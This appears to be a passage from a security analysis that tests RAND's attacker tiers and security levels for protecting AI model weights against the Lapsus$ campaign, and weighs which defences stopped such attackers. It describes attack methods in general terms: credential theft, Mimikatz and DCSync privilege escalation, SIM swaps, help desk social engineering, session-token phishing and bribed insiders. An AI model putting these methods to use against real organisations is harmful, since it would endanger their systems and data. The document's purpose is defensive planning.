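Several security firms had a low opinion of the group's technical ability. Tenable titled its July 2022 analysis "Brazen, Unsophisticated and Illogical", and SecurityScorecard called Lapsus$ "technically unsophisticated" in January 2023. The Board cites both reports, but its own account is more mixed.

The best evidence that Lapsus$ belonged to OC2 is that investigators did not see it use any zero-days. Nevo and colleagues score OC2 at 2 and OC3 at 4 for finding and using individual zero-days, so a group that never used one looks more like OC2. But this is weak evidence. Zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, and a group that could get in with a stolen password had no reason to buy one, whatever its members were capable of.

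Lapsus$ also relied on publicly available tools. Microsoft, writing about this group alone, reports that after logging in, the attackers used AD Explorer to list every user and group in Active Directory and identify accounts likely to have higher privileges. They then searched code repositories, internal documents and chat channels for those accounts' passwords, or broke into the servers that ran such systems.

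Lapsus$ used two techniques to gain further privileges. They ran Mimikatz, a well-known program that extracts passwords from a computer's memory, and they used DCSync, in which the attacker poses as one of the directory's servers and requests password data. Once they had administrator privileges, they copied the whole directory database with a utility built into Windows.

When Lapsus$ gained full control of a victim's cloud account, they created their own administrator accounts, redirected all the company's email to one of those accounts and removed every other administrator, which locked the company out of its own cloud systems. These steps required no new techniques, but someone who had only bought a password would not know how to carry them out in an unfamiliar network.

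The estimate that 40 to 60 percent of Lapsus$ compromises involved exploiting Active Directory is the most striking figure in the case against the label, but it may not distinguish OC2 from OC3. The Board gives the estimate in a passage about unpatched flaws. If the firm that made it meant flaws that already had a fix, the figure cannot separate the two classes, because RAND scores both at 4 for exploiting such flaws. RAND's scores do differ for expanding access after a first login, at 3 for OC2 and 5 for OC3. The methods that Microsoft describes are therefore better evidence of OC3-level skill than the percentage, although nobody counted how often those methods failed.

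Some of the other evidence covers more groups than Lapsus$. In their introduction to the review, the Board's chair and deputy chair credit Lapsus$ itself with unusual speed and creativity, but their observation that some attacks seemed automated refers to the wider set of groups. The most advanced tools in the review also relate to that wider set. They include BlackLotus, malware that loads before the operating system, and malicious drivers signed with stolen certificates. The Board does not attribute BlackLotus to any one group, and its source for the drivers is an article about Scattered Spider, so neither shows that Lapsus$ had such tools.

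The evidence that Lapsus$ itself understood how its victims worked is stronger, because Microsoft also found this. That knowledge made a phone call to a help desk convincing, but a purely technical measure of skill would miss it.

"Unsophisticated" thus fairly describes the group's tools but not how it used them. The tools matter less for the classification because RAND's definitions refer to the attackers' experience, not the novelty of their methods. The record indicates that at least some members had professional-level skill, but not how many.

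### The class that fits best

The answer also depends on which of RAND's two instructions a reader follows. The definitions set an upper limit for each class, so an operation that clearly exceeds the OC2 limit goes into OC3, even if it falls far short of ten professionals with $1 million. For attackers who match no class, RAND advises choosing the closest one. A reader who follows that advice could reasonably choose OC2 if they give most weight to money and infrastructure, but would choose OC3 if they give most weight to people.

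The examples given for each class are not enough to place Lapsus$. OC3 includes "many world-renowned criminal hacker groups", and Lapsus$ became famous, but "many" does not mean all, and fame is not one of the factors. OC2 includes capable groups when their attacks are untargeted or of low priority. That would fit a break-in that began with whatever login happened to be for sale, but not an attack for which the group had studied the company and hired someone to call its help desk.

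The ceiling rule is the better guide because it is part of the definitions, and it puts the group's larger operations at the low end of OC3. The clearest case is the attack on BT/EE, in which the group hijacked hundreds of phone numbers. The case for Nvidia is fairly strong, since the trial evidence shows several people planning the attack and a hired caller. The case is weaker for Microsoft and Okta because the public accounts do not establish how many people took part in either intrusion or what they spent. One capable person might have managed each within OC2's limits.

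The choice between OC2 and OC3 matters most for how a company plans against insiders. If it treats Lapsus$ as OC2 and builds to SL2, it will have defences against phishing and stolen passwords, but it will have to add protection against recruited employees who sell their logins, which otherwise comes only at SL3. If it treats the group as OC3, it will have that protection but will also prepare for zero-days, which Lapsus$ never needed.

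## Do resource-based tiers underrate persistent attackers?

Whether Lapsus$ belongs in OC2 or OC3, there is a more basic objection to RAND's scale. Its classes rank attackers by the resources they can put into one operation, and Lapsus$ put in little by the standards of organised crime. If modest resources can achieve what that group did, resources may be the wrong basis for ranking attackers, and an AI developer that plans by them may prepare for the wrong ones.

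### The case against ranking by resources

The Cyber Safety Review Board came close to making this objection. It called the attacks "consistently effective" against some of the best-resourced and best-defended companies in the world, although it acknowledged that some attempts failed. In *Cyber Safety Review Board’s examination of the Lapsus$ attacks*, Board member Robert Joyce (2023) wrote that the attackers used "surprisingly low-cost and well-known techniques". A security researcher told the Board that defenders often give threats from juveniles too low a priority. A scale that labels its lowest class "amateur attempts" could encourage that habit, even though its definitions don't mention age.

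The strongest case that resource-based tiers underrate persistent attackers starts from the fact that a single scale hides differences in speed, motive and fear of getting caught. RAND's scores give the odds for one operation, but a persistent attacker can keep trying. Money and skill matter little if one help desk worker will reset a password for anyone with a convincing story. An attacker who wants attention will also carry on after a break-in stops making financial sense. On this view, a developer that ranks threats by budget would spend heavily on defending against exotic attacks and leave its help desk exposed to attackers it has classed as weak.

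### What the scores give weak attackers

This argument is weaker for deception and stolen logins. The experts behind the scale gave poorly funded attackers a good chance of succeeding with those methods, as these feasibility scores from RAND show.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Use of exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
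| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting one's own candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Only three of the 38 methods score as high as 3 for a lone amateur, and Lapsus$ used all of them: social engineering, exposed credentials and software flaws that already have a fix. A 3 for social engineering means an amateur has roughly even odds of making progress by deceiving someone.

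This agreement does not count as a successful prediction, because RAND published the scores in 2024, after the campaign. RAND also cited Lapsus$ among its examples, so the experts may have had the group in mind.

The scores also support a narrower version of the objection. Between OC1 and OC5, the score for social engineering rises only from 3 to 5, while the score for direct access to zero-days at scale rises from 1 to 5. An attacker's budget is therefore a much better guide to whether they can use a stock of zero-days than to whether they can deceive a help desk.

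The scores look most doubtful for bribery. OC2 gets a 1, meaning at most a 20 percent chance of success, yet Lapsus$ recruited paid insiders, and others have done so since. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident response business Mandiant, describes financially motivated attackers who bribed employees or contractors for their company logins in 2025. These cases do not prove the score wrong, because it allows for some successes and nobody has counted the offers that employees refused. But the reasoning becomes circular if a group is classed as OC3 because it bribed someone, since no successful bribe could then count against the score for OC2. A fair test would first class groups by their people and money, and then count how often their offers worked.

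Extortion has the same scores as bribery, but the evidence on extortion is thinner. The Board learned from targeted companies and from attackers' public comments that attackers can coerce phone company staff as well as bribe them. People loosely connected to the groups it studied also published security workers' personal details and used false emergency calls to send armed police to their homes. Most of this harassment was meant to retaliate or to stop investigations, not to gain access to systems. It is evidence that such people are willing to threaten others, but not of how often threats gain them access.

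The Okta intrusion may not contradict RAND's low scores for vendors, even though Lapsus$ came in through an outsourcing contractor. RAND has separate entries for vendors that hold information and for services that a company uses, and a contractor whose staff log in to a company's own tools could fall under either. Under a broad definition, breaches through third parties rose to 48 percent of incidents, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*, a summary of Verizon's yearly study of data breaches. Mandiant traced only 5 percent of its 2025 cases with a known entry route to a compromised third party.

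All these scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection, which includes MFA, single sign-on, basic security training and limits on what each employee can open. RAND did not publish scores for companies at SL2 or SL3, so the table shows that a weak attacker endangers a company with basic protection, but not how much the attacker's odds would fall with better protection.

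If the victims were as well defended as the Board often suggests, Lapsus$ beat harder targets than expected from the table, and the scale may well underrate the group. But if basic mistakes had left the victims closer to SL1 at the points Lapsus$ attacked, the group did about as well as the experts would expect.

A high score also covers only one step towards the weights, so it is not the chance of stealing a model. An attacker who must complete three steps, each with an independent 50 percent chance of success, completes all three one time in eight.

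### Attackers who differ in kind

RAND responds to the complaint about a single scale by saying that its classes are cumulative, so defences that stop teenagers also help against states.

There is good evidence that states use cheap criminal methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025) describes a 2021 campaign by APT29, which Google links to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers got into European organisations with logins probably obtained from someone else's password-stealing malware. Some of one target's computers had been infected shortly before the hackers used a stolen session token to enter its Microsoft 365 system. The report also describes Russian military hackers who buy malware and server space from criminals, partly because losing a bought tool does them little harm and partly because it makes them harder to identify.

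Lapsus$ and spies use some of the same methods to break in, but they behave differently afterwards. Mandiant found that spies went undetected for a median of 122 days in its 2025 cases, compared with 14 days across all its investigations. Lapsus$ expected to lose its access within hours and cared little about being noticed. A company preparing for spies might keep its logs for years and search for hidden intruders. Neither measure helps much against someone who needs only an afternoon. The company has to respond fast enough to cut off the intruder's access while the copying is still going on.

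RAND's cumulative security levels are supposed to prevent this kind of gap, but they work only if the company has implemented the lower levels. RAND generally recommends that a company make one level's controls mature and effective before investing in the next, but accepts that a company in a hurry may have to work on several levels at once. A single scale is most misleading for a company that starts with the highest levels because the attackers there sound more frightening.

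### What persistence does to the odds

The feasibility scores describe a single operation. RAND warns that if a class of attackers is likely to make many attempts, "the aggregate likelihood that one of them will succeed will be higher", but it does not calculate how much higher.

If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose, with invented figures, that a caller has a 2 percent chance of fooling a help desk on each attempt, while a much stronger attacker tries once with an 80 percent chance of success. The caller matches the stronger attacker's chance after about 80 independent attempts, and after 100 has an 87 percent chance of at least one success.

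Real attempts are seldom independent, because they often succeed or fail for the same reason. If a help desk requires proof that no caller can fake, for example, every call will fail. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the company requires such proof, and that otherwise each call has a 4 percent chance of success. A single call still has a 2 percent chance overall, as before. But 100 calls now have only a 49 percent chance of at least one success, and no number of calls can raise that chance above 50 percent.

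The same invented figures show the difference between removing a weakness and making it harder to use.

| Situation | Chance of success in 1 attempt | Chance of success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at 2% | 2% | 87% |
| Route closed with 50% probability, otherwise 4% per attempt | 2% | 49% |
| The same, but each attempt on an open route is half as likely to work | 1% | 43% |
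| The same, but the route is half as likely to be open | 1% | 25% |

In the last two rows, the company has halved the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It might do this by training staff to be more suspicious, which makes each call less likely to work, or by changing the procedure so that suspicion is no longer needed, which makes the route less likely to be open. A score based on a single attempt would rate the two improvements as equal, but against an attacker who tries 100 times, the training lowers the risk from 49 to 43 percent, and the change of procedure lowers it to 25 percent. This is a real weakness of scoring single operations, regardless of how one views Lapsus$.

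A company can also reduce the number of attempts. If it notices the calls and blocks the caller after five, the 49 percent falls to about 9 percent. A closed route may reopen when the company changes contractors, grants exceptions or hires new staff, so an attacker who returns a year later may face a different help desk.

The formula does not apply directly to RAND's scores, because they cover whole operations, and one operation can include many phone calls. OC2's reference attacker has several weeks, so the score of 4 for social engineering already allows for some persistence. Lapsus$ kept trying a few employees until one let it in, according to the executive who spoke to KrebsOnSecurity, but those attempts were all part of one operation. Persistence raises the odds above the published ones only when attackers mount several operations against the same company.

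When resource-based tiers underrate persistent attackers, RAND's 20 percent cut-off for calling an attack feasible becomes hard to defend. Ten independent operations, each with a 15 percent chance of success, have about an 80 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that RAND's rule would reserve for a higher security level could then be worth adopting much earlier.

Lapsus$ is a weaker example of this than it first appears, because it spread its attempts over dozens of companies. If an attacker makes one attempt at each of 100 companies, with a 2 percent chance of success each time, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one company is breached, but each company's own risk is still only 2 percent. Because the public hears about the company that was breached, a group that tries many famous companies can look highly capable against any one of them. For an AI developer, the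 relevant number is the total number of operations against it by all attackers.

A broad search by one group can still lead to a targeted attack by another. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes groups that use high-volume methods to gain a foothold at many organisations and then pass the access to partners. The median time between the first break-in and the partner's arrival fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant interprets this as a sign that many groups now prepare access directly for a partner instead of selling it on the underground market. Assigning each group a tier separately would understate what they can do together.

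### How often criminals attack

Security firms' published incident figures cover all industries, so they are only a rough guide to how many attempts an AI developer should expect. They do suggest that criminals break into companies far more often than states do. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2025 that Mandiant responded to almost four times as many financially motivated intrusions as state-backed ones in 2024. It added that national security practitioners nonetheless give crime much less attention.

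Newer figures from Mandiant are based instead on threat clusters, which are sets of activity that its analysts track as one attacker. Financially motivated clusters made up 41 percent of those it observed in 2025, down from 55 percent the year before, while espionage clusters rose from 8 to 16 percent. Criminal clusters therefore outnumbered espionage clusters by nearly seven to one in 2024 and by about two and a half to one in 2025. The other measure gave a ratio of almost four to one for 2024. The two measures are not interchangeable, because one cluster may be responsible for a single intrusion or for dozens. The criminals' lead seems to have narrowed, but the cluster figures are not enough to tell by how much.

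Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) draws on a larger collection, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary by the security firm Positive Technologies, attributes 87 percent of the activity by outsiders to organised crime and 15 percent to state-affiliated groups, a ratio of nearly six to one. The shares total more than 100 percent, presumably because some cases fall under both.

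All these ratios probably overstate the criminals' share. Investigators can count only the intrusions that somebody discovered, and criminals who want a ransom have to announce themselves. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The figures also leave out failed attempts, so they cannot be used to calculate the success rates missing from the Lapsus$ record.

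The label "financially motivated" also describes an attacker's motive rather than their tier. It covers everyone from a lone thief with a bought password to a large ransomware gang, so nobody can tell from the totals how many attackers resembled Lapsus$. A group that stole mainly for fame might not be counted as criminal by this measure. Mandiant saw attempts to make money in only 30 percent of its 2025 investigations. The other 70 percent may include spies, criminals who were stopped early and people with other motives.

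The figures on entry routes are a reason not to prepare only for another Lapsus$. Software flaws were the most common route in 2025, at 32 percent of the Mandiant cases with a known entry route. Voice phishing (deceiving people by phone) came second at 11 percent. Stolen credentials accounted for 9 percent, down from 16 percent the year before, and email phishing and insiders for 6 percent each. These last four routes also total 32 percent, so attacks on people and logins were about as common as attacks on software. The balance depends on the system under attack. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* put voice phishing first in break-ins to cloud systems, at 23 percent.

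Most of the insiders in those cases were North Korean IT workers who took jobs under false or stolen identities. That fits RAND's scores, which rate placing a candidate as feasible only from OC4 upwards. However, the shares do not measure how hard each route is. Many attackers may choose a route because it takes little effort to try, even if it seldom works.

### When the weakest process decides

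An attacker needs only one way in, so a company's risk depends heavily on its weakest route. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company has five independent routes: four with a 5 percent chance of letting an attacker in, and a help desk with a 50 percent chance. An attacker who tries all five has a 59 percent chance of getting in. If the company cuts the chance on each of the four stronger routes to 1 percent, the overall risk falls only to 52 percent. If it instead cuts the help desk's chance to 5 percent, the overall risk falls to 23 percent.

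The Board found that expensive security software on employees' computers did not protect their accounts from social engineering. Sometimes the weakness was in another company's procedures. Attackers planted malware on the sales systems of phone shops, stole shop devices that could change customers' service, and recruited shop workers. These workers tend to be poorly paid and lightly vetted, and they can move between companies without anyone keeping track. A company that sent login codes by text message was relying on the security of all those shops, however much it spent on its own.

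RAND agrees with the critics on this point. It writes that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another, and that distinct methods can be independent paths to the weights. Its study combines a scale of attackers with a broad list of attack methods. The objection therefore applies to a company that uses the attacker classes without the list of methods, such as one that announces it can resist OC3 after buying better malware detection tools.

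Resources matter again once a company has blocked the easy ways in. An attacker who can't get past the help desk or buy a working login has to find an unknown flaw, compromise a supplier or recruit someone with real access, and the scores for those methods differ sharply between attacker classes. A scale of resources is therefore a reasonable guide to who can break into a company only when its basic procedures work, since almost anyone can break in when they fail.

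A developer can't easily tell whether its own procedures are adequate. Before Lapsus$ phoned their help desks, the victims presumably thought theirs were.

### Attackers who want attention

Security planners' frequent assumption that attackers will give up once a break-in is no longer worthwhile works less well for people who break in for fame. The Board found that Lapsus$ demanded payment but rarely followed up, and the FBI told the Board it was not aware of the group selling any stolen data. Among the wider set of attackers in the Board's review, some sent one company several demands with different amounts and deadlines, and others asked a phone company for only a "small reward/fee" to delete its data. People who care mainly about money would probably have been better organised.

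A company's fame also affects whether attackers target it. Security researchers told the Board that attacking and publicly shaming highly visible companies raised the group's standing among other criminals. Leading AI developers may therefore attract more attempts of this kind than a less famous company with equally valuable secrets, and a tier defined by a budget ceiling does not account for this.

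RAND's classes, however, limit what an operation can spend, regardless of whether the attacker wants a profit. RAND accounts for motive in its feasibility scores, which allow for attackers' willingness to take risks. An unusually careless attacker could therefore outperform the scores for their class, especially for bribery, though it is unclear by how much.

Seeking attention can also work against the attacker. Lapsus$ lost access by boasting about it, and its publicity helped researchers and police follow its activities. Attackers who are indifferent to profit also won't necessarily persist against a particular company. The Board describes Lapsus$ as moving swiftly from one target to the next, as one would expect of people who could get the same attention by breaking in elsewhere. A developer that attackers target for its name should be less confident that they will move on.

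### Models that rate more than resources

Security teams also describe attackers in other ways, several of which separate things that RAND combines. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) rates an adversary's capability, intent and targeting separately, each on five steps from very low to very high. Lapsus$ would probably rate moderate for capability, which in this guide means moderate resources and expertise that can support multiple successful attacks. For targeting, it would rate high against a company whose staff and suppliers it had studied, and low when it used whatever login was for sale.

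Intent is harder to rate. The guide gives a low rating to an adversary who seeks sensitive information without worrying about detection, and higher ratings to those who hide in order to keep their access. It reserves the top rating for those who want to cripple or destroy an organisation's core work. Lapsus$ would rate low when it stole data openly and perhaps very high when it deleted a victim's systems. Rating the three factors separately shows the group's focus on particular companies, but the intent scale can still underrate attackers who steal data without hiding.

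The drawback is that three ratings with five steps each give 125 combinations, and the guide leaves each organisation to judge how the ratings add up to a likelihood of attack. Two security teams could again reach different answers, which is the problem RAND wanted to reduce.

Intel's Threat Agent Library, described in Timothy Casey's 2007 paper for the company, sorts attackers into about 20 types without ranking them. The types differ in attributes such as skill, resources, access, legal and ethical limits, and whether the attackers try to stay hidden. Lapsus$ would fall between two of them, the "sensationalist", who wants attention and will use any method to get it, and the thief, who simply wants profit. An employee who sold a login would need a separate entry. The library makes motive and carelessness about exposure hard to overlook. But because the types are unranked, a developer can't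 use them to promise protection "up to" a certain type, and a policymaker can't use them to demand more security in steps as models become more capable. The library also doesn't specify how many attempts an attacker might make.

The model that deals most directly with persistence is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which Jack Jones developed and the standards body The Open Group publishes. It defines risk as the frequency of losses multiplied by their size. An analyst estimates that frequency by multiplying the number of attacks expected in a year by the chance that each one succeeds. In FAIR, Lapsus$ would be a source of frequent attacks with a moderate chance of success, and the size of each loss would depend on what the group took.

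Small groups do not necessarily pose the largest risk, even when a tier model counts how often they attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that small criminal groups attack a developer 20 times a year, with a 5 percent chance of success each time, and that each success costs the developer $10 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. Suppose also that a state attacks once every two years with an 80 percent chance of success, and that each success costs $1 billion. The expected loss from the state is $400 million a year, so the state is the larger risk. If both took the same thing and caused the same loss, the criminals would be the larger risk, because they succeed once a year on average and the state only 0.4 times. The comparison depends on whether attackers with modest means can reach a company's most valuable assets or only its less valuable ones.

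FAIR's drawback is that it requires numbers. Victims seldom report failed attacks, and nobody knows what the theft of a frontier model would cost the public. Average yearly loss is also an awkward measure for weights, since the first theft can't be undone and a second may add little harm. A FAIR estimate may look precise while resting on guesses, whereas RAND presents its classes as approximate.

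A developer could keep RAND's classes and borrow only the frequency from FAIR. RAND's definitions include a yearly number of operations for OC4 but not for OC1, OC2 or OC3. Even a rough estimate of how many operations of each class to expect in a year would help the developer decide when a method with a 15 percent chance of success needs a defence.

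## Which defences stopped such attackers, and at which security level do they appear?

Lapsus$ did not get into every company it attacked, and the Cyber Safety Review Board examined what made some more resilient than others. RAND's benchmarks list the defences a company should have at each security level. Comparing them with the Board's findings shows which level a company must reach to have the defences that seem to have worked.

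### What the resilient companies had in common

The Board found that hardware-backed FIDO2 keys held up best. When an employee registers a key with a website, the key creates a secret tied to that site's address. At each login, the site sends a fresh challenge, and the key uses the secret to produce a response. A fake site has a different address, so it can't get a usable response. The employee also has no code to read out to a caller. Some attackers ran fake sites with Evilginx2, a toolkit that collects passwords and session tokens while the employee logs in. This method can defeat typed codes, but it can't defeat a login tied to the real site's address.

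The Board also describes companies that used authentication apps or tokens as especially resilient. This seems to conflict with its evidence that attackers wore employees down with repeated approval requests. Number matching may partly explain the difference. It requires the employee to enter a number from the login screen instead of just tapping "approve". Someone woken at night by a request can't approve it by reflex because the number is on the attacker's screen, although a persuasive caller could still supply it. The Board calls number matching an improvement for some organisations and considers codes sent by text or phone call inadequate for most.

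Resilient companies also noticed odd account activity quickly, but a fast response was not always enough against Lapsus$. Okta suspended the contractor's account within an hour of escalating the alert, and the intruder still viewed customer data.

Preparation limited the damage once an attacker was inside. Lapsus$ sometimes joined the calls where victims planned their response, and in one case took over a screen share and deleted systems while the victim watched. Companies that had already arranged a separate way to communicate could work without the intruder listening. Others did not know which systems they could safely shut down, and had to update their inventories during the attack.

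Expensive security software on employees' computers did not protect accounts against deception, though the Board notes that defences against password-stealing malware rely on it. Attackers can also remove such software. One victim found that the intruders had deleted its detection system from its cloud environment, and the victim later installed a second one as a backup.

### How firm the evidence is

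The Board gathered these findings from interviews, written answers and public sources, with no control group. It does not say how many companies with hardware keys were attacked, or how many of those kept the attackers out. Its evidence can show that a defence was present where an attack failed, but not how much the defence contributed.

Companies that buy hardware keys probably differ from other companies in many ways. Suppose, with invented figures, that well-run companies repel 80 percent of attacks and badly run ones 30 percent, with or without keys, and that 70 percent of the well-run companies have keys, compared with 10 percent of the badly run ones. If the two groups are equally large, companies with keys will repel about 74 percent of attacks and companies without them about 43 percent, even though the keys made no difference.

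Both the interviews and the way hardware keys work support using them, since their design explains why a fake login page fails. The keys also block this kind of attack entirely, which matters most against an attacker who keeps trying.

The evidence for the other measures is weaker. One organisation ran an awareness campaign for almost 100,000 employees and contractors and reported a dramatic improvement in their ability to spot simulated phishing. The Board gives no figure for the improvement, and spotting a test email is easier than resisting a fluent caller who knows the company's procedures. Another company, also a victim, began to check employees' identities by video before resetting their MFA, but the Board does not report how many impostors this has stopped.

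RAND (2024) cites a study of insider cases at the US Defense Department between 1985 and 2017. In almost 40 percent of the cases in which an employee was convicted of taking material out, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports training staff to report such behaviour. But the figure covers only offenders who were caught, and colleagues may have had longer to notice them than they would have to notice a support worker who sells a login once.

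Recent incident figures do not establish how well these defences work either. Attackers got in with stolen credentials in a smaller share of Mandiant's cases in 2025 than in 2024. Stronger logins may be pushing attackers to deceive people by phone instead, but the share would also fall if attackers exploited more software flaws. Because Mandiant investigates break-ins, it sees few of the companies whose defences held. Measuring a defence's effect would require counting attempts against companies with and without it.

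The Board uses "resilient" both for companies that repelled an attack and for those that recovered quickly with little lasting harm. Quick recovery helps a company whose systems went down much more than one whose secrets were stolen, because the attackers still have their copy after the systems are restored.

### Where the matching controls appear on the scale

The table below shows the lowest security level at which RAND lists a control against each main step in the Lapsus$ pattern. Some of these controls are partial.

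| Step in the attack | First level | Control at that level | Stronger control later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in with a bought password | SL1 | MFA for accounts with sensitive access, by text message or app | SL2: FIDO keys for sensitive interactions |
| Reusing a stolen session cookie | SL2 | A new FIDO check for each sensitive interaction, or after a short period such as 60 seconds | None specific to cookies |
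| SIM swap | SL2 | FIDO keys instead of text codes for sensitive interactions | SL3: first steps towards phishing-resistant MFA for everyone |
| Repeated MFA prompts | SL2 | FIDO keys instead of prompts for sensitive interactions | SL3: as for SIM swaps |
| Help desk reset | None by name | Nearest is SL2: training on social engineering | SL5: no recovery of lost keys to the weights |
| Access through a contractor | SL2 | Security review of all new vendors | SL3: vendors with access to sensitive material must match the developer's security |
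| Bribed insider | SL3 | Insider threat programme; approval by two people for changes to sensitive code | SL4: advanced insider programme and occasional integrity tests |
| Passwords in shared files | SL1 | Ban on sharing passwords | SL2: training on handling credentials; secure storage for the weights' decryption keys |
| Known flaws that have a fix | SL1 | Updates within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | SL2: 7 days for personal devices, 21 for production systems |
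| Bulk copying | SL3 | Automated alerts for unusual traffic in sensitive interactions | SL4: hardware limits on output from the systems that hold the weights |

The login entries look stronger than they are. A company can meet SL1 with codes sent by text message, which an attacker can intercept with a SIM swap. At SL2, RAND requires FIDO keys, but only for sensitive interactions, meaning direct access to the weights, to code that can reach them, and to code or settings that affect the system's security. An ordinary email, chat or customer support account may not count, and Lapsus$ could start an attack from any ordinary account.

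Wider use of phishing-resistant MFA first appears at SL3, and only by reference to another document. RAND ties each of its first four levels to a stage in a "zero trust" model from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Zero trust means giving people the least access they need and continuously verifying that their access is legitimate. SL3 corresponds to the third stage, Advanced, at which an organisation "begins to authenticate all identity using phishing-resistant MFA", according to Microsoft's guide to the model. A company could therefore reach that stage before converting all its accounts, and an attacker would look for the ones that remained.

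The help desk is the clearest gap. None of the five benchmarks includes a rule for checking who is calling before staff reset a password or register a new MFA device, although the outside standards that RAND adds at SL3 may cover it. RAND lists "alternative (less secure) authentication or access schemes" among its attack methods, and a careless help desk fits that description. The omission matters because an attacker who persuades the help desk to register a new key can get past even the strongest login with a genuine FIDO key of their own.

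RAND's SL5 rule removes this route for the weights by allowing no recovery, so anyone who loses the password or key also loses the data. No company could run its email that way. The Board suggests more practical checks for phone companies, whose staff face much the same problem with SIM swaps. The companies could ask for identity documents over video, or, when a customer can't provide good proof, wait up to 24 hours and tell the account holder about the request in the meantime. A company help desk could use the same delay, though it would lock some honest employees out for a day.

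Controls on contractors, for example, are easier to write down than to carry out. The SL2 entry covers the review of new vendors, with less on support firms that have worked for the company for years. After the attacks, companies that kept their outsourcing contractors found it hard to verify the contractors' security, and most contracts did not clearly assign responsibilities. The Board cites a 2022 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which only 34 percent of respondents believed that a supplier would tell them about a breach. More than half had suffered a breach through a supplier in the previous 12 months.

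To counter insiders, RAND asks at SL3 for background checks on all employees, and for extensive screening every six months of those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. These checks might expose an applicant with a false identity, like the North Korean workers who made up most of the insiders in Mandiant's 2025 cases, but they would probably miss a support worker with a clean record who later accepts a bribe.

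Hardware keys make that worker's login harder to sell, because a physical key can't be sent in a chat message. But the worker can still log in and act for the buyer, as the Board found some recruits did. Requiring a second person's approval helps here, because the buyer has corrupted only one of the two people needed. At SL3, this rule covers changes to sensitive code, so it would not stop the worker from copying documents for the buyer.

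A ban on sharing passwords is similarly limited. It forbids an administrator from keeping passwords in a team spreadsheet, but RAND does not explicitly ask anyone to search shared drives, code and chat channels for passwords people have left there. Lapsus$ searched these places, and a company that searched them first would find many of the passwords an intruder would use.

Real-time controls on bulk copying first appear at SL3. The SL1 benchmark includes a log of who opened the weights and when, which helps an investigation but does not interrupt a theft. SL3 alerts respond to signs such as a sharp rise in traffic or unusually long connections. They apply only to sensitive interactions, so they might not catch someone copying source code unrelated to the weights or their security.

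The scale introduces detection and response at lower levels than most of these steps. At SL1 a company has tools that report suspicious logins, but its security team may be a single person. At SL2 it has qualified staff on call at all hours, which matters when an alert arrives close to midnight, as Okta's did. The benchmarks do not mention a separate communication channel for use during an attack, although the Board found it valuable and it costs little to set up.

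### The case that the scale already covers Lapsus$

By SL3, every step in the table except the help desk reset has at least a partial control. SL3 also requires two independent security layers, each of which should keep the weights safe even if the other fails completely. A caller who tricks the help desk into handing over one account should therefore still face another barrier. On this reading, the Lapsus$ campaign is no reason to change the scale, because a company with everything on the SL3 list would have been a much harder target than the companies Lapsus$ breached.

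Some of the failures strongly support this reading. The Board heard of intrusions through unpatched or badly configured Active Directory systems and through administrators' passwords kept in spreadsheets. An organisation that leaves old flaws unpatched or lets staff share passwords does not meet even SL1, whatever it spends on security. A company that relied on text-message codes and lost an account to a SIM swap may have met the SL1 login rule and still been breached, which also fits the scale because RAND expects SL1 to stop only the most trivial attackers.

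The weakness of this reading is that it calls for SL3 defences against a group whose money and infrastructure look more like OC2. SL3 includes a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the workforce, whichever is larger, as well as frequent sweeps of data centres for intruders and tests by an elite outside team. A developer that plans only for OC2 will stop at SL2. SL2 requires hardware keys for access to the weights but not for ordinary accounts, and it doesn't include an insider programme or automatic alerts for unusual copying.

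Such a developer can introduce hardware keys for all staff, search for stray passwords and set a strict procedure for resets before it meets the rest of SL3. These are small projects compared with rebuilding how researchers access the weights. RAND presents its benchmarks as a starting point for companies to adapt, so moving a few controls down a level is consistent with its advice. The Lapsus$ record is a good reason to do so, even for someone who accepts the ranking of attackers.

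### Written controls and working controls

The other reading is that the levels are cumulative in principle but not necessarily in practice, since a company can buy the more impressive measures first. It could isolate the servers that hold its weights and still have a help desk that resets logins for anyone who sounds convincing. RAND describes SL2 as mainly applying the fundamentals everywhere, and says the most important concern at that level is to leave no "blind spots". SL2's threat model also excludes insiders, so a company can complete that level and still have a large gap, which RAND itself points out.

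A company can have an excellent update policy for its own machines and still be breached through an employee's personal device. According to RAND, the breach of the password manager company LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, and a fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years. The Board's review also found that attackers compromised employees' personal devices and used them to get into corporate systems. RAND's benchmarks address this at SL3, where personal devices either cannot join the company network or must meet the company's security rules.

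Rules also fail when they depend on everyone remembering them. RAND gives the example of millions of emails meant for the US military that went to addresses in Mali because people typed ".ml" instead of ".mil". At SL3 it therefore recommends that companies enforce security policies through software wherever they can. For the same reason, it warns that a rule requiring two people to approve a change is ineffective if the system has a "force submit" option or if someone can edit the files directly. A company with such a loophole could truthfully say that it had adopted two-person approval, but an attacker with one stolen login could get around it.

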